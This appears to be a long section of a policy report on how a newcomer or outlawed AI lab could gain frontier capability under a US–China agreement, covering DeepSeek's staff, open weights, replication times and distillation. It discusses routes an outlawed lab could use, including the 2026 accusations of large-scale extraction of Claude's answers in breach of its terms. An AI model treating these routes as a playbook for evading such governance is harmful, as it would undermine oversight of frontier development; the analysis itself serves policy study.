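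In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on V3.2 (an improved V3) and V4. The list of names had grown to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations, or 53.5 percent, had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Eighty had some American affiliation. The Key Team, now defined as the people named on all seven papers, still had 31 members.

The counts cover everyone DeepSeek credited, and V3's list included 30 people who labelled data and 17 in business and compliance. Someone credited on every paper may also have left. V4's list of about 270 researchers and engineers marks ten who have left, including three members of the original Key Team, and omits a fourth, Fuli Luo. By that list, 27 of the 31 original Key Team members were still at DeepSeek in April 2026.

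The bigger problem is that OpenAlex sometimes confuses people who have the same name. Zegart and Johnston describe Zhenda Xie, a Key Team member, as one of the most influential researchers with long American experience, and say he spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a society for optics researchers. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, which relies on the researchers' own websites and profiles, reports that he studied at two Chinese universities and interned at Microsoft's laboratory in Asia. OpenAlex has probably merged him with a physicist. In the Hoover data, Liang moves between China and the United States several times, although Tan writes that he never studied or worked outside mainland China. The list of American institutions also includes a children's hospital, a drug company and a health insurer.

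Such mistakes mostly add foreign experience to people who have none, so the true share with purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 53.5 percent. College Towns looked up the 18 core contributors to R1 and found the education of twelve. Eleven had studied only in mainland China, and the twelfth went on from there to a doctorate in Hong Kong. There are also errors in the other direction. One researcher on an image model had been an intern at Nvidia, which doesn't appear among the American institutions in the Hoover study.

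### What the minority with American experience could have brought

The Hoover Institution describes the 80 people with American affiliations as the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, and says most are now in China with methods they learned in the American research system. The average isn't very informative, because it can rise a lot if the catalogue confuses one professor with someone at DeepSeek. Even if the average is right, the kind of experience matters more than the amount. Of the 49 people in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Their 65 American institutions are mostly universities. Google is the only one that trains frontier models, and only one person was affiliated with it.

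Those people could have brought good research habits, fluent English and friends in American labs whom they could ask for advice. Publication records show none of this, and one such friend might have helped more than a year at a university. But hardly any of them could have brought first-hand knowledge of how to train the best model in the world, as Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan did when they left OpenAI for Anthropic. On the public record, DeepSeek seems to have reached V3 with almost nobody who fits the definition of a veteran.

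A more important foreign influence might have been Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998. College Towns finds that several DeepSeek researchers studied or interned there, or had advisers who worked there. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, earned his doctorate in a joint programme with the laboratory. Meta's and Google's laboratories in Paris played a similar role for Mistral. A country that has never hosted such a laboratory can't create one quickly, but it can hire people who trained in one elsewhere.

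Newspapers often described DeepSeek's staff as inexperienced, which Zegart and Johnston dispute. The Key Team's median member had 501 citations in February 2025, against 338 for the authors credited on OpenAI's o1. Many of those 501 citations were probably to DeepSeek's own papers, which would inflate the team's figure. Citations also don't measure experience with large training runs. Tan quotes a headhunter who said that DeepSeek wanted people with three to five years of work experience at most and rejected those with more than eight. Liang explained that real innovation often comes from people "who don't have baggage".

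These accounts are compatible, since a new computer science PhD from Peking University may have published several good papers without ever having had a job. Tan reports that DeepSeek turned down candidates with anything less than a gold medal in programming or mathematics competitions, and that it paid more than ByteDance. A host government that copied this approach would be hiring for exceptional ability instead of experience, and paying a lot for it.

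### Growth and departures in 2026

DeepSeek had about 150 people when it released R1, and more than 300 by the time of V4. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company said in June 2026 that it wanted to at least double the size of every department. It advertised 33 kinds of job. By then it had raised 50 billion yuan, about $7.5 billion, in its first round of outside funding. In September it opened about 150 more positions for engineers with two to ten years of experience. None of these positions were in research.

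DeepSeek had changed its hiring policy a good deal since the headhunter described it. The new jobs were in running its online services, its data systems and the computing platform for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Cui Tianyi, who leads the team hiring for these jobs, said that everything in computing becomes vastly more complex at large scale. An outlawed lab with few users could do without much of this work, but it would still need some of it, because the same engineers maintain the systems that run training jobs, evaluations and the practice environments for agents. DeepSeek came close to the frontier in early 2025 with its first 150 people, but it evidently doesn't think 300 are enough to stay close now.

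Several well-known people have left. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, a Chinese business article whose title means "nobody from DeepSeek founds a start-up", lists four:

- Fuli Luo became head of Xiaomi's MiMo lab in November 2025.
- Bingxuan Wang joined Tencent's Hunyuan team at the end of 2025.
- Chong Ruan became chief scientist of a self-driving company in January 2026.
- Daya Guo joined ByteDance in April 2026 as one of the people in charge of its agents.

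All four were in the original Key Team. Luo left DeepSeek before it published the R1 paper. Departures have become rare since the company began raising money, because long-serving staff now hold share options in a business that investors value at over 500 billion yuan (about $75 billion). Liang built the company with inexperienced people who have since gained experience, and he told investors that his greatest risk was failing to keep the team together.

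V4 came out anyway, in the month Guo left. This fits the idea that a group can keep most of its know-how when a few members leave. It doesn't prove that the four were replaceable, because most of them were still at DeepSeek during much of V4's development and had time to teach their colleagues. From MIRI's point of view, the more worrying effect is on the companies that hired them. Each move gave a lab first-hand experience of V3 or R1 that it had lacked, without anyone having to cross a border.

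### The labs that started later

Lambert thought in late 2025 that some Chinese companies had begun serious work on large models only after seeing DeepSeek succeed, and that many had needed six months to get roughly level with the best open models (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025). Lambert follows these models closely, but this is an offhand judgement and he doesn't say how he measured it.

It can't apply to all the companies he mentions. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and trained a model with 130 billion weights in 2022. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, dates from 2023, and its founder, Yang Zhilin, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote well-known papers on language models with researchers at Google. Both companies started early, so Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, and Meituan, which delivers food, are better examples. Xiaomi and Meituan both released large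 open-weight models during 2025. But Xiaomi had been training small language models since 2023, and Meituan had bought a language-model start-up that year, so neither started from scratch.

Matching the best open models is also easier than matching the frontier, because DeepSeek had published its weights and a detailed recipe. Six months is therefore an estimate of how long a rich technology company with plenty of engineers and some chips takes to repeat well-documented work. That is still much faster than most of the breakaway labs.

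Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert's account of visiting most of the leading labs in spring 2026, explains why a delivery company would build its own language model. Chinese technology companies like to own the technology they depend on, and they expect language models to be central to their products. Similar American companies would buy the service. If this is right, the number of Chinese labs near the frontier is better evidence of willingness to pay than of a rare skill that many companies have.

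Lambert calls these companies "perfect fast-followers". Chinese researchers seemed to him more willing than American ones to do unglamorous work and to accept that their own ideas would not go into the final model. He also found them well suited to problems that others have already shown to be solvable. Several lab leaders told him they wanted a more ambitious research culture, and some doubted it would come soon. If the frontier halted, a lab could catch up by working this way, but to go further it would need the skills that these leaders say are in short supply.

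### Students as core staff

Lambert and another member of the same group both noticed how many of the people building the models were still students. Interconnected (2026), a blog on technology and China, describes "interns" who are doctoral students, stay for one or two years, and have the same access to data, chips and software as permanent employees. Their average age is in the mid-twenties, and most have never studied abroad. According to Lambert, OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships.

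The labs told their visitors that they don't regard professors, or people with long industry careers, as a good source of talent, because the field is too new for older experience to help much. Universities don't have enough chips for students to test their ideas, so professors are happy to lend students to a lab that will let them publish. Some labs said they split their chips 3:1:1 between research, pre-training and post-training, and others said research got about half. Students there can therefore run many experiments, even though Chinese labs are generally short of chips.

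This is the best available evidence about how fast beginners become useful. A year or two seems to be enough when students work every day beside people who have done the work before. If tacit knowledge took five or ten years to acquire, as it did for the bomb designers, labs wouldn't put doctoral students at the centre of their most expensive projects. The evidence doesn't cover a lab where everybody is a beginner. DeepSeek in 2023 came closer to that, and its first large model was more than a year behind.

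The visits also provide only limited evidence. The group spent nine days in four cities, and many of its conversations were off the record. Another member warned, in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, that the people they met were doing their best to make a good impression. A reader who said they worked at one of the labs told Lambert that the rivalry between labs was real and that visitors hadn't been allowed to see it.

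### Easy to learn, or easy to learn in China?

One reading of this evidence is that the know-how spreads easily and a newcomer needs very few veterans, or none. The strongest support is that Chinese labs with different hiring policies have reached similar results. DeepSeek hired graduates. Z.ai, according to Tan, recruited experienced people from Microsoft and Alibaba. Moonshot's founder had trained in the United States. On SWE-Bench Pro, a public test of repairing real software, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 58.6 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 58.4 for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and 55.4 for V4. If veterans were decisive, the companies that recruited them should be clearly ahead of DeepSeek, and they are not.

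These labs are not independent, though. They read each other's papers, and Kimi K2 took its architecture from DeepSeek-V3. Researchers told Lambert that changing labs is normal, and in Beijing he could visit Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Meituan, 01.ai and Tsinghua University within 36 hours. Once one Chinese lab has learned something, the others can probably pick it up within months. Some labs may also have saved work by training on the answers of stronger models such as Claude. So the similar scores could mean that the know-how is easy to acquire, or that one community acquired it once and shared it.

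The second reading is that DeepSeek succeeded because China already had nearly everything else. In the first Hoover study, the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had connections to 368 Chinese institutions, including 53 people connected to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates, 21 to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua. To find 150 exceptional graduates, a company needs tens of thousands of good ones to choose from. China also had internet companies that had hired and trained machine learning engineers for a decade, and a hedge fund with 10,000 chips. Hardly any country that might host an outlawed lab has all this. The United Arab Emirates had money and thousands of rented chips, but its Falcon models didn't stay near the frontier.

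Most attempts failed even in China. Dozens of companies announced large language models in 2023. 01.ai, whose founder Kai-Fu Lee had run Google's business in China, stopped training very large models in early 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi are therefore exceptions, as Mistral and Anthropic were.

The second reading explains more of the evidence, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. China's main advantage over a small country was its large supply of very good young researchers, and they can emigrate too. DeepSeek needed about 150 people, few of whom would have been on a list of experts to watch. A rich host could try to recruit a similar group from abroad, and it would have far more candidates than if it needed people like Tom Brown. The recruits would have to be willing to join an outlawed lab, and they would need chips and a year or two to practise.

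It could now also recruit from DeepSeek. In 2023, almost everyone who had worked on a frontier model was at, or had recently left, one of a handful of American and British labs. By 2026, DeepSeek alone had credited 356 people on models that came within months of the frontier, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai must have hundreds more. An agreement led jointly by the United States and China would have to keep both groups from leaving.

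## How much can a newcomer learn from papers and open weights?

A government that couldn't recruit anyone from DeepSeek could still read its papers and download its models. Public releases like these can show a newcomer that something can be done, which helps it decide where to put its money. They can also give it a method, if the developer has described one, and a finished model that it can use and build on without knowing how it was made.

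Once one lab makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put effort into repeating it, which can speed them up. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. The physicists who read about the TEA laser also knew it could be built, but an AI lab with chips can test its guesses much faster than they could.

### What a developer gives away with open weights

An open-weight release usually consists of the weights, a short file describing the network's layout, and enough code to run the model. Anyone can read the whole architecture from these, including the kind of details that outsiders had to learn about GPT-4 from a podcast guest. They can also give the model any input, record what happens inside it, and continue training it on their own examples. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts over 100,000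 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that people have derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

The weights are only the end result of training. Nobody can work out from them what mixture of data the developer used, how often the run crashed, or which ideas the team tried and dropped. A paper published alongside the weights may cover some of this, but seldom the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

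A few projects publish their training data and code along with their weights. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tülu 3, did this with Olmo 3 in late 2025 and also released checkpoints from different stages of the run. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. A newcomer can learn from such a project by repeating a run, changing one setting and comparing its checkpoints with the published ones. Hugging Face's engineers made this kind of comparison and noticed that SmolLM3 was learning badly.

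Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with about a sixth as many training tokens, partly by learning from other models' answers. But its largest version has 32 billion weights, a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Olmo's records won't include the problems that appear only in very large runs, which are the ones a new lab would most want experienced staff to handle.

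### How long others took to repeat a result

Outsiders have repeated several famous results with only part of the method in public.

| Original | Who repeated it | What was public | What was missing | Time and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI (May 2020) | Meta, with a core team of about 11 | Architecture, size and rough data mixture | Weights, training code and most of the data | 23 months; about as good |
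| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes (late 2020) | An academic group led from the University of Washington | An outline of the design | Exact architecture, loss functions and training methods | About 7 months; clearly worse |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (September 2024) | DeepSeek, with about 200 people credited | That OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and a few examples of the model's reasoning | Training method and data | About 4 months; comparable |

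Meta was the first to deliberately copy GPT-3 and publish the result, but 23 months is a poor measure of how hard the copying was. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but didn't publish it for another year. It had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. In May 2021, Naver in South Korea announced a model with more weights than GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised about $35 million, did the same that August. By September 2022 there were at least twelve other models of roughly GPT-3's class.

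Google was slower, though it had the staff, money and chips. It took about a year and a half to produce a better model, probably because its managers did not yet think scaling up language models was a priority. This kind of delay is unlikely to happen again, because governments and investors everywhere now know what large models can do, just as governments knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb would work.

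None of the twelve came from a university or state laboratory working alone, a very small company, or a volunteer group. French state agencies gave BLOOM a computing grant worth about $3.4 million, but Hugging Face ran much of the project. A secret state project could have gone unnoticed.

The best-known volunteer group, EleutherAI, set out in 2020 to copy GPT-3 and give the copy away. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model with 20 billion weights. Two people did most of the work, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips. Training it took less than a third as many operations as training GPT-3, so the group seems to have lacked compute more than knowledge. Its members had spent a year training smaller models, which one of the leading contributors thought had helped a lot.

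Copying became much cheaper during those two years. By rough estimates made in 2022, GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and Meta's about $1.7 million. Most of the saving came from a newer generation of Nvidia chips. The estimates can't show whether Meta also saved money by running fewer experiments, because they are based on the same assumed ratio of total spending to final-run cost for both companies.

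Engineers had also turned part of the skill into software. In 2020, few people knew how to split one model across thousands of chips. In April 2021, Nvidia researchers published a method, along with a new version of their Megatron-LM program. Meta, EleutherAI, AI21 Labs and the BLOOM team all used the program. In March 2022, DeepMind published its Chinchilla study, which gave any newcomer that had waited a better training recipe for free. The study implied that a model of about 15 billion weights, trained on more text, could match GPT-3 with a third of the operations.

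A newcomer trying to repeat GPT-3 would still have needed people who could follow the recipe. One rough calculation from 2022 assumed that more experienced teams waste less compute on failed runs. With $10 million for compute, four people with two years' combined experience of training models with billions of weights could plausibly have repeated GPT-3. With $3 million, it would have taken four engineers with at least a year's experience each. With $1 million, only the staff of a leading lab could have done it, because nearly everything would have had to work the first time. These figures are mostly judgement, but they suggest that a small group with modest experience could repeat a two-year-old result if it had enough money to cover failed runs.

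AlphaFold 2 is a better test of how far an outline can take a strong team. DeepMind won an international protein-prediction contest with it in late 2020 and explained the general design, but kept back the details until its full paper on 15 July 2021. An academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold, the same day. RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 percent on the contest's proteins, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. The academic team used 64 chips for four weeks, and Epoch AI estimates that this came to about half as many operations as AlphaFold 2 used.

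The missing details probably explain several of those ten points, and the smaller amount of compute might explain some of the rest. But David Baker, who led the group, had worked on predicting protein shapes for over twenty years. His team could guess what DeepMind had left out because it knew the problem as well as almost anyone.

OpenAI disclosed even less about o1, and competitors followed faster. Google and Alibaba both released reasoning models before the end of 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI notes that some of these followers used several times less compute than OpenAI. It also reports hearsay that Anthropic had its own version working about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than the public dates suggest.

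DeepSeek could follow o1 quickly partly because o1 was mainly an advance in post-training. A lab that already had a strong pre-trained model could try the idea without paying for another enormous pre-training run, and DeepSeek had just finished V3. DeepSeek described its method in the R1 paper and published the weights, so the next followers started with much more than it had. A newcomer can now download a strong pre-trained model and start from there.

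Meta, DeepMind, Baker's group and DeepSeek already knew the field, so they could fill gaps in a published account from their own experience. A newcomer would probably take longer than they did.

### How far behind are open models?

A newcomer that only wants a good model can download one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

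The measured lag depends a good deal on the day chosen. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its four-month estimate by averaging over every day from January to 28 May 2026. Its method is lenient, however. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the same data would give a lag of six months.

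A model can also be much further behind in some skills than in others, which a single number doesn't show. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out in July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested how well it could hack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

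The lag is also long on some tasks unrelated to security. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Developers can also prepare for public tests, which probably explains part of the difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of V4's lag. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate may be too low for the same reason, and because leading companies don't always release their strongest models. A company may have reached a given score privately months before the public date used in these estimates.

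The trend over time is even less reliable than the current figure. Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

A similar forecast has already failed. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would close on that date. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had not believed the forecast, because the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months throughout.

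*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains part of why it is hard to compare open models' lag over time. Models from 2023 get so little right on today's tests that their ranking is mostly noise, and today's models get nearly everything right on tests from 2023. So the gap may not have widened, even though Epoch AI found a lag of four months in 2026 and an average of three months from 2023 to late 2025.

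The lag also doesn't show how long open developers will need to match the current best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. In June it matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both. On Raschka's index, open models took at most five months to pass Fable 5, but nobody could have known that in June.

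### What would still be available under the agreement

Leading American companies publish much less than they did in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, its architecture and the proportions of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all of these, and its announcement of o1 described the general approach without the method. Luong explains that companies have strong reasons to treat their training know-how, infrastructure design and data mixture as trade secrets, because their advantage depends on them. These examples don't show how fast publication is declining across the field, and Chinese companies still publish a great deal.

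Several developers have changed their minds about open weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026 and said only that it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba releases the weights of most of its models but has often kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after seeing DeepSeek's success. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026.

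Governments have also considered restricting access to models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, cite press reports from July that Beijing was considering export limits on China's most advanced models. The heads of Chinese labs told them they had felt no pressure to close their models, and DeepSeek intends to stay open.

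The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) believes that China publishes weights to make other countries dependent on its technology, and that it has begun to make money from this. If so, the supply of open weights could shrink even without an agreement. However, the committee's chairman wants to restrict Chinese models, so he has reason to stress the danger.

An agreement led by the United States and China would cover the governments of nearly every company that publishes strong open models. Those governments could stop new releases fairly easily, since a company can't publish a model without attracting attention. They couldn't recall earlier releases, because anyone can keep a copy of K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 or the Olmo 3 data on ordinary disks, and thousands of people already have. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the British institute's warning that the hacking skills of open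 models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Every few months of delay in starting the agreement would therefore add stronger models and papers to what a newcomer could keep. Companies might also hurry to publish during the negotiations, before a ban took effect. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict releases before agreeing on anything else.

If frontier development then halted, the public record would stay nearly as useful as on the first day. An outside lab could start from an open model about three months behind the best one, but closing that gap would take it much longer than three months. The closed companies went from K3.1 Pro's level to 368 points in three months with thousands of staff and enormous amounts of compute, and none has published how. The outside lab would have to work out the missing steps itself, with Olmo's records to practise on.

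If the members continued development in a joint project instead, the record would go out of date as fast as the project advanced. The project could keep its methods secret, but it would have trouble hiding what its models could do if the public were using them, so an outside lab would keep learning which goals were achievable. DeepSeek and the other followers knew little more than that about o1, but they already had strong models and people who knew how to train them.

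## How much can a newcomer learn from a stronger model's answers?

A lab that can question a stronger model gets far more than DeepSeek got from OpenAI's announcement of o1, because it can ask about whatever it wants its own model to learn and then train that model on the answers. This method is called distillation. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Toner (2026) called the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

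### How a student learns

The lab starts with a pre-trained student model. It collects questions, such as maths problems or broken programs, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. It throws out the bad replies, checking them automatically where it can, for example by running the code. Then it trains the student to predict each reply one token at a time, just as the student learned to predict web pages in pre-training. Afterwards the student tends to answer new questions the way the teacher would. If the replies included the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns to work through problems in steps.

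Researchers originally used the word for something narrower. At each point in a reply, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, the original method adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the looser sense that most people now use, the lab has only the text. For each token w that the teacher actually wrote, it reduces

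L = −log q(w)

Suppose the teacher model gives "flu" a 60 percent chance and "cold" 30 percent. A student model trained on these probabilities gets both numbers from one example, while a student trained on a written reply gets only one word, such as "flu". Over very many replies the two methods aim at the same result, because the teacher will write "cold" about three times in ten. A lab that has only the text therefore needs more examples.

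In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that companies selling access to their models don't reveal what the original distillation method needs. Outsiders can use that method only with open-weight models, which they can run themselves.

The answers in public training datasets have become much longer. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's RLHF Book teaching material compares Alpaca (2023), which had 52,000 questions and about 10 million tokens, with OpenThoughts 3 (2025), which had 1.2 million questions and about 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from about 200 tokens to more than 8,000, mostly because the newer examples contain long reasoning.

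### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek ran a well-documented experiment of this kind in January 2025. Its engineers used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open-weight models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Epoch AI writes that they used R1's full probabilities for each next token, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes ordinary training on the generated text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. An outsider with only R1's replies could have done the same.

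| Model | Weights active for each token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
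| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

AIME is a hard American maths competition for school students, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier maths problems. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent.

The smallest student, which would fit on a phone, beat GPT-4o on both maths tests. On GPQA it was only nine points better than guessing. A student can learn a way of working from R1's examples, such as checking a step and trying another approach, but it also needs facts to answer science questions. Those facts have to come mostly from its own pre-training, and a small model has less room for them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distils from larger ones, also do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

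Smaller students were also worse at maths. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-weight student scored less than half as much as the 32-billion-weight one. DeepSeek built its two smallest students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised in maths, and the 1.5-billion-weight student would probably have done even worse if it had started from an ordinary version.

The 32-billion-weight model gives the most useful comparison for a newcomer. DeepSeek put the same pre-trained model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher, and the result did worse than the student on every test. At that size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked better than discovering how to reason. Copying also took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens, so three passes over them would total 12 billion, less than a thousandth of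 the data on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3.

But none of the students, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, matched R1 on any of these tests. DeepSeek's engineers concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond what people can do may still require stronger pre-trained models and more reinforcement learning.

### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI estimated from the R1 students that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A lab that wants a model for one narrow skill can therefore save a great deal of compute.

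The saving in compute looks smaller for a model that is good at many things. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they come from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Olmo 3's roughly sixfold saving in training tokens came only partly from distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold but probably not tenfold, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

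One of these examples is a saving in data and another is a saving in model size, and neither converts neatly into a saving in chips. If the saving in chips were fivefold, for example, matching a run as large as Grok 4's would still take about 50,000 H800 chips for three months, instead of 260,000.

Distillation also gives a lab indirect access to compute, since the seller's chips produce the answers the lab pays for. Lambert observes that some Chinese labs have more money than they can spend on chips, because export rules limit the supply. An outlawed lab with a rich backer and few chips would have the same reason to buy answers, if anyone would sell to it.

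### What a teacher doesn't provide

A newcomer with a good teacher model can avoid paying experts to write thousands of example solutions. It can also use the teacher to grade its own model's answers, or to clean raw data, which Lambert thinks is the purpose of most distillation. If the lab is weak in some area and has no training process for it, the teacher's examples can quickly improve its model a lot.

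A stronger model's answers, like open weights, don't show how its developer trained it, so they are little help to a newcomer that pre-trains its own model. The newcomer can avoid most of the pre-training work by starting from open weights, but then its main job becomes post-training, and distillation covers only the beginning of post-training.

Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes the rest of the work as "a long, strenuous process". Writing good questions is now often harder than getting answers to them. The staff also have to choose a teacher model, and the strongest model is often not the best choice. Two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great trouble updating their methods to use the strongest models, and sometimes a smaller model was a better teacher. Training on some teachers' answers even makes the student worse,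 for reasons researchers don't fully understand. This is a separate skill, and Lambert suspects Chinese labs have become very good at it.

To train a model that reasons well, the lab also has to run its own reinforcement learning. The model in training has to make its own attempts at each task, because another model's attempts don't show where this one goes wrong. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and the lab can't avoid that work by using a stronger model's answers. The lab also needs practice environments and the software to run them at scale.

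R1's students did well without any of this, but they were copying a model that had already been through it, and they stayed below its level. Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, and that its contribution is falling. Relying on it may even hold a lab back. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* cites the investor Kevin Xu's argument that labs that depend on distillation to get near the frontier will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead.

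### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China. It gave a figure and a list of targets for each:

- DeepSeek: more than 150,000 exchanges, on reasoning, on grading answers, and on politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions.
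- Moonshot: more than 3.4 million, on reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, data analysis and computer vision.
- MiniMax: more than 13 million, on programming and tool use by agents. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its queries to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from technical records, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It uses the accusation to argue for tighter chip export controls. It could also count the exchanges much more reliably than it could judge how much they improved anyone's model.

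Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have had a real effect on V4. He estimates that the other two labs collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax accounting for most of them, which is enough to improve post-training meaningfully. Even so, he doubts that it was crucial. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that the effect "has been oversold" and does not expect Chinese labs to suffer badly if they lost access.

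OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the House of Representatives that month, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. DeepSeek's published defence covers only pre-training. The R1 paper says that V3 was pre-trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not add these answers deliberately.

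Governments then joined the dispute. In an April memorandum quoted by Daily AI Bites (2026), the White House conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The same month, a House committee voted 43 to 0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*). The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and those that help them. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese labs much.

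In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The Chinese government rejected the accusation and said its AI companies had made their progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation. Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely, since Fable 5 became generally available only weeks before K3's release.

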